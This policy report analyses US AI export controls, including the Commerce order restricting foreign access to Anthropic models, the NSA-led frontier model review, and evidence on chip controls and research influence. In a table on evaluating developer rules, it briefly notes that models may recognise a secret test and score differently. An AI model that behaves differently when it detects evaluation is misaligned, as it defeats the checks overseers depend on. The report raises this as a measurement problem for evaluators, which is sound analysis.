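Kessler also testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review like the one for licence applications, and that the law did not require one. An official could therefore cut off every foreigner's access to two models with less scrutiny than a single shipment of chips to China would get.

The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick doubted that this was lawful. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires before the government controls an emerging technology. Kessler's answer explains how BIS usually handles letters to companies, but not why a letter that relied on the Act's emerging technology provision could skip that process.

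### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that models with these abilities could interest such agencies, but finds no precedent for using the second provision against every foreigner. It is hard to see how that provision applies to a legal technology company's staff in Canada.

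Even if both provisions applied, the department would have to show that giving someone access to a model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch". A user sends text to a server and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the design or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

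BIS had taken the same view of cloud services in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarises BIS's position that a company hosting software on an American server does not export it when foreigners use it remotely, as long as they cannot download it or receive controlled technology. The pending Remote Access Security Act also suggests that BIS lacked the power to restrict such use.

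The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic itself has complained about. But distillation takes a huge number of exchanges, and a user learns almost nothing about the model from one answer. The risk would justify limits on mass querying more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer could be controlled technology. Suppose a user in China asks how to build a part for an advanced chipmaking machine, and the model supplies details that are not public. An American engineer who emailed the same details would be exporting them, and there is no obvious legal reason to treat the model's answer differently. Under this theory, it would not matter whether the user ever receives the model. But the theory covers only answers that contain controlled information, while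 Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and identified no such answers.

Harvard Law Review also mentions an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely. Anthropic would struggle to use this exception, because its better argument is that customers never receive the software. Sanctions law covers some cloud services but exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

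A court would probably find that ordinary use of a model is not an export. But courts may never rule on the question, because the department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued and the Export Control Reform Act limits judicial review. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power doesn't settle it either, since that rule regulates chips in foreign data centres. Companies that sell AI services to foreigners could therefore still receive a similar order.

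### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed an order on reviewing new models ten days before Lutnick's first letter. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process with four steps:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models".
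3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, which can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

A developer that planned to give its partners a model on 1 October could let the government start testing it on 1 September. The public release might come later. An earlier draft of the executive order had allowed 90 days for testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*.

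The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release. A security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* argues that the president could not have gone further without Congress, because existing law offers no obvious way to make developers submit their models. But the order leaves every department's existing powers intact, so Lutnick could restrict Anthropic's models without formally contradicting it.

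The NSA can classify a model even if its developer declines to hand it over. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that developers cannot see or contest the test (Breaking Defense, 2026). Refusing access may also have consequences, since Kessler warned in his July testimony that BIS could restrict a model if its developer ignored the order's process, S&P Global reported. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. De Mooy identifies a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in this period.

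Ropes & Gray (2026) expect that a voluntary scheme with many participants could become the standard by which others judge a developer. They also warn that foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems creates a target for attackers. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon could fall outside the scheme.

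The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. An official said the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished around 10 September. Smaller developers that did not see the draft are at a disadvantage because they may not know what the government will ask of them.

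### One agency sets the test and judges it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. If the test is badly designed, no expert outside the process can catch the mistake. The Federation also criticises the lack of criteria for trusted partners, who get early access to the most advanced models.

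Under one proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a water utility, for example, could find out whether it qualifies.

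The research centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Many rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might be reluctant to tell it that its test is wrong. They could still catch technical errors, but exposing a political decision would require giving Congress access to the results or giving developers a right to appeal to someone outside the department.

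De Mooy recommends publishing the threshold and keeping the test methods secret. Export rules for encryption have long listed the key lengths that bring a product under control without revealing how intelligence agencies break codes. A threshold for AI is harder to write because an ability is less precise than a key length. But the government could describe one in words, such as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and keep secret which networks it uses in the test.

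### Emergency order, voluntary window or standing licence

A standing licensing rule would bar developers from releasing certain models until an agency approved them. The United States has no such law for AI. China has required filings for generative AI services since 2023, and its regulators also check how models answer political questions.

| | Emergency order | Voluntary window | Standing licence |
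|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Takes effect at once, usually after release | Up to 30 days, before release | Weeks or months, before release |
| Predictability | Low, because the company learns the terms from a letter | Moderate, with a known time limit but a secret threshold | High, if the law states thresholds and deadlines |
| Likely errors | Cuts off harmless users on little evidence | Misses developers that decline | Delays safe models; approves dangerous ones that pass the test |
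| Room for political misuse | Large, because a few officials can single out one company | Moderate, through private pressure and the choice of partners | Depends on the criteria and the right to appeal |

The government needs some emergency power because people may discover a dangerous ability only after a model's release. Its June order took effect the day Lutnick sent it, but it also cut off people who were using the models to repair software. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", so even those on it could not count on keeping access.

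A licence would produce errors too, even with a good test. Suppose that developers submit 20 models a year, two of them dangerous, and that the test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. On average it would stop

2 × 0.9 = 1.8 dangerous models and 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 safe ones,

so half of all refusals would be mistakes. A developer should therefore be able to see why its model failed and ask for a second test.

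Any of the three measures can also fail if users can switch to another model. The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether models with freely available weights had the same abilities as Anthropic's. If they did, the order mainly hurt lawful customers, since an attacker could download one of those models instead. Officials should make this comparison before they restrict access to a model, and repeat it as open models improve.

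BIS could make its approach more predictable without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry the government, then use a temporary category in the export rules to publish a control on all models with those features. This would treat developers alike, but it would not settle whether BIS has the authority to regulate access.

Congress could settle that question with a law requiring a short review for models above a published threshold. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, as under Gottheimer's bill. The same law could allow emergency orders but make them expire after 14 days unless other departments agreed to an extension and the developer had a chance to challenge the evidence. Under that limit, Lutnick's order would have expired on 26 June, and he would have needed the other departments' agreement to keep Fable 5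 offline.

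## Measuring whether a control worked

The order against Anthropic's models lasted only 19 days, so nobody can say much about its effect. American chip controls have been in force since October 2022, which gives researchers four years of data. People who accept the same data still disagree about whether the controls work, usually because they judge them against different goals or have different ideas of what would have happened without them.

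### The method

An evaluation has four steps:

1. Name the goal. BIS justified the 2022 rule by China's military modernisation and surveillance, but many supporters mainly want American AI developers to stay ahead. The rule could achieve one of these goals and not the other.
2. Pick an outcome that someone can measure, such as the number of AI chips in China.
3. Estimate what would have happened without the control. The effect is the difference between that estimate and the actual outcome.
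4. Allow for delays and stockpiles. Buyers who expect a control stock up, so its effect may not appear for years.

A simple before-and-after comparison leaves out the third step. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and the other destinations covered by that year's rule had accounted for 20 to 25% of its data centre revenue. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, licensed sales to China of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, were $2.4 billion. That was about 2% of total revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The controls caused only part of the fall. Nvidia's sales elsewhere had grown enormously, the earlier figure covers more countries and products, and the Chinese government had turned away chips that the US government allowed.

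Economists estimate a control's effect by comparing companies it affects with similar companies it doesn't. If sales grow by 2% in the first group and 10% in the second, the control has probably reduced the affected companies' growth by about eight percentage points. Nobody can compare China with an identical country that faced no controls, so estimates of the effect on its computing power or its models depend on assumptions about what it would otherwise have bought.

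### China's computing power

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, partly because researchers count different things. Epoch AI has counted chips by owner, and its *Geopolitics of AI* also counts them by the country where they ended up. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes chips that Chinese companies rent. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) uses data on large AI computing clusters.

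| Source | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner | Leading AI chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, by country | AI compute that has ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese compute, including rented and smuggled chips | About an eighth |
| CNAS | Large AI clusters in early 2025 | About 14% |

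Smuggled chips explain much of the difference between Epoch AI's two figures. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, roughly 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. These shares imply a world stock of about 22 million, of which China has about 2 million, or 9%. Without the smuggled chips, China's share would be about 6%.

Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for China's AI compute as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little. But the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, and researchers would have to have missed about six of every seven chips in China for the two countries to be equal.

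Analysts can also examine single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company statements to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the largest American data centre's capacity. The Huawei site's computers draw 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 kilowatts for a real H100.

Researchers can trace what limits Huawei's chip production, so it is better evidence of the controls' effect than the gap in AI compute between the United States and China. Five American companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and their spending would have put the United States ahead even without the controls.

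Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory holds it back most. Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

- 750,000 use slower memory, which Chinese factories can make in large amounts.
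- 430,000 use Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled in 2024, or memory smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

Only about a third of the chips with high-bandwidth memory rely on a Chinese supply. BIS restricted exports of this memory in December 2024, but Huawei's output in 2025 was a poor measure of that control because the company was still using stockpiled memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

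Other estimates differ widely. Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that US officials thought Huawei could make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips that year, a judgement that reportedly helped persuade the White House to allow H200 sales. Two million of them would equal about 1.5 million H100s, less than 7% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's under either estimate, but the choice of estimate greatly affects calculations of how much imported chips would add.

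### How far Chinese models lag

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one index and measures how long a Chinese model takes to reach the score of an earlier American one. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the gap between open-weight models (those with published weights) and closed ones at four to eight months.

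The open-weight gap is often a stand-in for China's lag because most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, but it is an imperfect measure. A Chinese company may keep its best model private, or publish it months after finishing it. It may also have distilled an American model, in which case a short lag partly reflects access to American models. Developers can also train models to do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use.

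The lag in months also depends on how fast the leader moves. If the leading model gains one point a month on some index and its rival is seven points behind, the rival lags by seven months. If both start gaining two points a month, the gap stays at seven points but the lag falls to three and a half months.

A chip shortage may reduce the number of customers a company can serve more than it reduces the quality of its best model. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices and weaker demand could also explain this gap.

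A rough calculation can test whether the lag fits China's shortage of compute. The United States has about seven times as much. On Barnett's range of 3 to 60 for the yearly fall in the compute a given ability needs, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would catch up with the leader's current ability in

log 7 ÷ log 60 ≈ 0.5 years to log 7 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.8 years.

The measured lag of seven months is within this range, but so are most other plausible lags. The calculation also assumes that the leading developers in both countries get the same share of their own country's compute, which nobody has established.

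### Two readings of DeepSeek's success

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models came close to the best American models in the winter of 2024–25, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. A company with inferior chips had found ways to train more cheaply, perhaps because it had no choice, and it published its methods for others to copy. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes a wider change, with efficient open-weight models gaining users and Chinese chips beginning to be used for training.

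Supporters of the controls reply that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. American developers can also use DeepSeek's methods, and they have more chips.

For V3, the badly drawn limit is the better explanation, though scarcity may well have encouraged the savings too. The evidence on newer models is less clear. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, and Reuters reported that it had used Huawei chips for some of the training. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that "training" covers both the expensive first stage and much cheaper later work, and that Huawei didn't say which stage used its chips. If DeepSeek used them only for the later work, V4 doesn't show that China can train a leading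 model without Nvidia.

According to The Indian Express, a study of numerical patterns in Chinese models' published weights suggests that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the study is right, these models are evidence of weak enforcement as well as efficient training.

Chinese executives disagree about the controls in ways that match their business interests. The president of Tencent, which needs Nvidia's chips, said the November 2026 remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China". An executive at Huawei, which sells competing chips, claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

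### The cost to American suppliers

Researchers can measure the effect on companies more reliably because they have many companies to compare. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its restricted lists, mainly the Entity List.

The economists compared these suppliers with similarly sized American companies in the same industry that exported to China but not to listed customers. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after. For share prices, they examined 250 events involving 156 suppliers and subtracted the movements that the wider stock market would explain.

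| Outcome | Change at affected suppliers |
|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 days of the announcement | Down 2.5% |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Employment | Down 6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average level |
| Capital investment | No significant change |

The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156. This was a one-time drop in valuation, not a yearly loss of income. Suppliers also ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared later listings or illegal resale. Within three years, they had not replaced the lost customers with others in the United States or allied countries.

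Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli later found that American equity funds with more money in these suppliers had more volatile returns and performed worse. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a complete loss of the Chinese market, which has not happened, and projects that American chipmakers would earn less and cut research.

None of these results transfers easily to Nvidia. Crosignani and colleagues studied rules that listed particular customers rather than rules that limited a chip's performance. Many of the suppliers in their study had trouble finding other buyers, whereas Nvidia had more orders than it could fill. Its revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, while its licensed sales to China were tiny.

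The listed Chinese companies coped better than their American suppliers. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue rose at suppliers outside the United States, especially those in allied countries. Crosignani and colleagues give ASML as an example.

Firms can't always replace the goods that a control restricts. After the United States tightened its controls on exports to China in 2007, affected Chinese firms' imports of the controlled goods from all countries fell by 55%, and their research spending rose by 49%. More suppliers or more research does not necessarily mean equally good products. If a company replaces Nvidia with Huawei, its number of suppliers stays the same even if each new chip is half as powerful.

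### The H200: forecast and outcome

In January 2026, BIS allowed H200 sales to China of up to half the volume sold in the United States. Analysts warned that China could buy almost 900,000 of the chips, more than twice what Chinese factories would produce that year. CNAS derived both figures from other organisations' estimates.

For the cap, CNAS started from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips. It judged from the H200's release date that 2 million of these were H200s, and added AMD chips equivalent to another 97,000. It then assumed that 85% had gone to American users, because the United States had about 85% of the AI compute outside China:

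2,097,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000.

The Council on Foreign Relations puts the cap at about 1 million because it assumes all 2 million H200s went to American buyers.

For Chinese production, CNAS averaged two forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and Bloomberg expected 600,000 plus 100,000 of a stronger model, which CNAS treated as equal to an H100. A 910C has about 76% of the H200's TPP, so the forecasts come to

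- SemiAnalysis: 300,000 × 0.76 = 228,000
- Bloomberg: 600,000 × 0.76 + 100,000 = 556,000

and the average is about 390,000 H200-equivalents. Epoch AI's later estimate of 880,000 is more than twice as high, and would make Chinese production about equal to the cap. The difference comes largely from the 750,000 chips with slower memory, which add some 375,000 H100-equivalents. "Twice domestic production" is therefore a fair description only if one leaves those chips out.

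Few of the H200s approved by the US reached Chinese buyers. Buyers had pulled back by May after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were still in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If five companies received that many, the total would be 50,000 chips, or 6% of the cap.

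Nvidia's accounts don't quite match the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* (Lewis, 2026) cites a forecast that the 25% fee would raise $6.5 billion, which implies a price of about $29,000 per chip if China bought 890,000. At that price, the stockpile would cost over $17 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales for the latest quarter. Nvidia may have recorded other sales earlier or not yet counted the stockpiled chips as sold. The stockpile figure, which comes from two anonymous sources, could also be too high.

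The policy has so far failed to keep China buying American technology, and it has probably raised much less money than forecast. It has also added little to China's computing power, mostly because Beijing has not admitted the 600,000 chips. If it did, they would add 30% to China's stock, which was about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Even undelivered chips can delay the production of others. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, because both need the same scarce memory. By that estimate, the chips in Hong Kong could have delayed up to 450,000 B200s. The number is lower if many of the Hong Kong chips came from the 700,000 H200s that, according to Lewis, Nvidia reportedly already had in stock in January.

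### China's countermeasures

Beijing never published a ban on the H200. CNAS reports that customs officials told shipping agents the chips could not enter, while other officials told companies to buy them only when necessary. This let the government admit some chips for favoured uses and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. Officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training, and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips. In August 2025, Beijing had already told companies to stop buying the H20, which left 700,000 of them idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

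China's import limits make the effect of American export controls harder to measure. By October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier. Washington had approved sales of this chip, so much of the shortage came from Beijing's limits. The high price is therefore weaker evidence than it would normally be that American controls were working.

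China's rare-earth controls put pressure on Washington to drop its own rules. In October 2025 China announced much wider licensing of rare earths, shortly after BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In November the two governments suspended both measures for a year. A study that counts only chips in China would miss the effect of suspending the US rule, which might have restricted other goods.

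China has also put more money into its own chip industry, raising 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third national chip fund in 2024. American controls help that industry by removing its strongest competitor, but hurt it by cutting off chipmaking machines and memory. So far the harm appears larger for AI chips, since Huawei can't make enough to meet demand. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, but a forecast can't show how the industry would have developed with Nvidia in the market.

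### Standards and security rules

Much less evidence exists on rules for developers, partly because the rules are so new. No published study appears to show that California's law or the EU AI Act made models safer or harder to steal. Evaluators could use several outcomes:

| Outcome | What to measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores on the same secret test, before and after the rule | Models that recognise the test |
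| Audit findings | Share of controls that work when an auditor tries them | Auditors who want to keep the client |
| Incident rate | Serious incidents per million agent tasks | Changes in how many incidents companies report |
| Staged intrusions | How often a hired team reaches the weights, and how soon the developer notices | Few attempts; attackers of different skill |

A reporting duty can make a successful rule look like a failure. Suppose developers have 20 incidents a year and report half of them. A new rule cuts incidents to 15 and raises reporting to 90%. The public count rises from 10 to 13 or 14, although incidents have fallen by a quarter. Regulators could correct for this by checking a random sample of company logs for unreported incidents.

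Staged intrusions avoid the reporting problem, but there are too few large developers to get results quickly. Evaluators would need about 58 attempts before the rule and 58 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the attackers' success rate from 50% to 25%. If they tested five developers once a year, each set of 58 would take almost 12 years. They would learn more from each attempt if they recorded how long it took and when the developer noticed it.

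Evaluators also need measurements from before a rule takes effect. Illinois will not require outside audits until 2028, so it could commission trial audits in 2027 and compare the results with those of the required audits. If a state can't audit every developer at once, it could choose the first ones at random, much as the regulator in Gujarat did with factories. The comparison would be rough with so few developers, but better than comparing volunteers with companies that refused.

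### Judging the claims about chip controls

Controls have probably reduced China's AI computing power substantially. The best evidence is Huawei's memory shortage and the large sums Chinese buyers pay for smuggled chips, not China's low share of the world's AI computing power. The New York Fed study makes a strong case that restricting sales to particular Chinese customers hurts their American suppliers, but it does not compare that harm with any gain in security.

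No available study can establish how many months of the model lag the controls caused, or whether China will have a stronger chip industry in 2035 because of them. Researchers can narrow the range of estimates by tracing the chips used for particular models, but they can't observe what would have happened without the controls.

The military goal BIS stated in 2022 is the hardest to assess. CNAS cites research on organisations that won several AI contracts from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership, so officials can't tell from a buyer's name whether a chip serves the military. Only intelligence agencies could find out what Chinese forces have had to do without, and they are unlikely to publish it.

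BIS can still prepare a better test of its remote-access rule. Before the licence deadline of 17 February 2027, it could record how much computing power Chinese companies rent in each country and state how much it expects that to fall within a year. It should also track rentals inside the United States, because if Chinese companies moved their work there, the rule would look more effective than it was.

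## Getting research into government decisions

A government can keep a control despite good evidence that it failed, because the officials who decide may see the evidence too late or not at all. Researchers therefore need to know how findings reach the people who write rules, and officials need to know how strong the findings are and who paid for them.

### How research reaches officials

Research on AI policy usually reaches governments in one of six ways:

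- Commissioned reports: A government or company orders a study and sets the question. In 2020 the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned one from Boston Consulting Group, which warned that a complete ban on chip sales to China would cost American firms 37% of their revenue.
- Public comments: Anyone can respond to a proposed rule or a request for ideas. In 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had thousands of suggestions for the government's AI plan to sift through, according to Mint's *A Peter Thiel protégé is leading Trump’s AI strategy against China*.
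- Testimony: Emily Weinstein of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a new export control regime to a congressional commission on China, CSET reports.
- Drafting help: Outside experts suggest wording to officials. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to write parts of that year's executive order on AI.
- Secondments: US law lets researchers from universities and some non-profits work in a federal agency for up to four years and then return to their employer.
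- Government posts: Researchers join the government and apply their own recommendations.

Anyone can comment on a rule, but often too late to influence its first version. The October 2022 chip rule began taking effect on 7 October, and BIS opened the comment period six days later. It had received 49 comments when the period closed in February 2023. A separate procedure for emerging technologies would have required comments first, but BIS decided the matter was too urgent to use it. The comments could affect only later revisions, while researchers already working in the government could influence the original rule.

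### Tracing influence

To find out whether a study influenced a rule, an analyst can check whether the rule's preamble, where the agency explains its reasons, cites the study. The analyst can also compare the wording of the two texts and check which came first.

Citations, shared wording and timing can all mislead about whether research influenced a government decision. An agency may cite a study to defend a decision it has already made, or leave out the study that persuaded it. Two texts may match because the wording in both came from a third. A researcher who recommends a measure shortly before the government adopts it may have heard about the plan from officials.

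Think tanks also have a reason to claim credit, because influence attracts donors. CSET's director wrote that a few of its analysts had contributed to the change in thinking behind the CHIPS Act, but acknowledged that the weaknesses in the chip supply chain had been known for decades. Internal memos would be better evidence of influence, but governments rarely release them within a few years of a decision.

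### CSET and the October 2022 chip rule

In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that China could build advanced chip factories only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it chipmaking machines. If all three refused, China would have to keep importing its best chips. In January 2021, CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* listed other things that China could get only from the United States and its allies, such as design software and advanced materials, and called for joint export controls.

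The October 2022 rule adopted the central recommendation by restricting chipmaking machines. But the United States acted before its allies, and the Netherlands and Japan followed only in 2023. The rule also went beyond the recommendation by restricting the most advanced chips. According to CSET, Saif Khan had said that export controls should be "crafted in a targeted way" with few side effects, but the chip limits applied to every buyer in China. They also gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to replace the imports that Khan and Flynn wanted them to depend on.

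The strongest evidence of CSET's influence is the government jobs its former staff have held. Khan became a director at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and later advised the Commerce Secretary, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*. His biography at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, shows that he held a post at the university while at the Council. Tarun Chhabra, another CSET fellow, became the Council's senior director for technology (Indiaspora's *Tarun Chhabra*). Ben Buchanan also moved from CSET to the Council, then became the White House adviser on AI (CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024)).

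Other evidence suggests that the government might have acted anyway. The background section of the rule cites a threat assessment by the intelligence agencies and earlier BIS decisions, but no think tank. The Dutch had kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, after American pressure. From 2020 to 2022, Thomas Krueger coordinated policy within the government on exports of chipmaking equipment (CNAS, *Thomas Krueger*). An official commission on AI and national security also urged reform of export controls (NSCAI (2021)), but its members included Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, so it was not fully independent.

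CSET probably gave the government useful analysis and people who understood it, but nobody outside the government can show that the rule would have been different without them.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's influence is easier to trace because others used its terms, as Google DeepMind did in its 2025 framework. A March 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice named RAND's SL3 as the minimum security goal for developers of the largest models.

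The final code, published four months later, dropped the reference to RAND. It still starts from the attackers a developer must stop, and its minimum is close to SL3. But developers can no longer measure themselves against a named level, and the code does not require protection against leading intelligence agencies. California left out security levels.

The dates again make it harder to trace the research's influence. Anthropic published its first AI safety levels in September 2023, a month before RAND's interim report on model weights. RAND also interviewed security experts from AI companies for its study, so some of its recommendations came from the developers it was advising. The study's main contribution was probably a common vocabulary, which officials in Brussels could use instead of inventing their own.

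### The California report and SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models by State Senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, published a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy on 17 June. The report recommended principles and took no position on any bill. Three weeks later Wiener expanded SB 53 and said the changes applied the report's principles. Newsom signed the bill in September.

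| Recommendation | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Make developers disclose their safety practices | Adopted, with the fullest duties for large developers |
| Report serious incidents to the government | Adopted |
| Protect whistleblowers | Adopted, but the bill already contained this in February 2025, before the draft report |
| Have outsiders assess risks, and protect independent researchers from legal threats | Mostly ignored; developers only disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
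| Avoid general thresholds based on the size of the developer | Changed; the law combines training compute with a revenue test |

The July version of the bill included yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. Newsom's second expert panel revived the idea of outside checks in November 2026.

The link between document and law is clearer here than in the other two cases, because Wiener and Newsom both credited the report. But most of the law's ideas did not originate in the report, since SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The experts may have influenced the outcome mainly by giving the governor grounds to sign a milder version of a bill he had vetoed.

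### How much evidence to wait for

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI can improve so quickly that proof of a danger may arrive after the harm. But a government that acts before it has proof may choose a rule that is useless or harmful.

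Stephen Casper and two colleagues argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof for regulation favours the companies that control the evidence. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades by funding research and insisting that the science was unsettled. AI developers decide which tests to publish, and researchers find it easier to measure familiar harms than new ones. Casper and his colleagues want governments to adopt 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as registering models and reporting incidents, without waiting for the scientific debate to end.

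Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, writing in *Science* in July 2025, put more weight on getting the evidence right but recommended similar first steps. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers. The two documents aren't independent support for these steps, because Bommasani had been a lead writer of the California report and all three leaders of the group behind it were among his co-authors.

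The two papers therefore disagree less about reporting duties than about stricter rules. A simple calculation shows why the cost of a rule should affect the standard of proof. Suppose that an accident would cause $10 billion of damage. A reporting rule that costs $20 million a year and makes the accident 10% less likely is worthwhile if the yearly chance of the accident without the rule is above

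20 million ÷ (0.1 × 10 billion) = 2%.

A release ban that costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance is worthwhile only above

2 billion ÷ (0.5 × 10 billion) = 40%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to this kind of reasoning in 2024, arguing that probabilities of unprecedented disasters are too unreliable to guide policy because there is no record of similar events. An advocate can justify almost any rule by choosing a large enough disaster. Supporters of early action can answer that doing nothing also relies on a guess about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has become weaker for ordinary cyberattacks by AI agents, because incident reports now provide a record, though an incomplete one.

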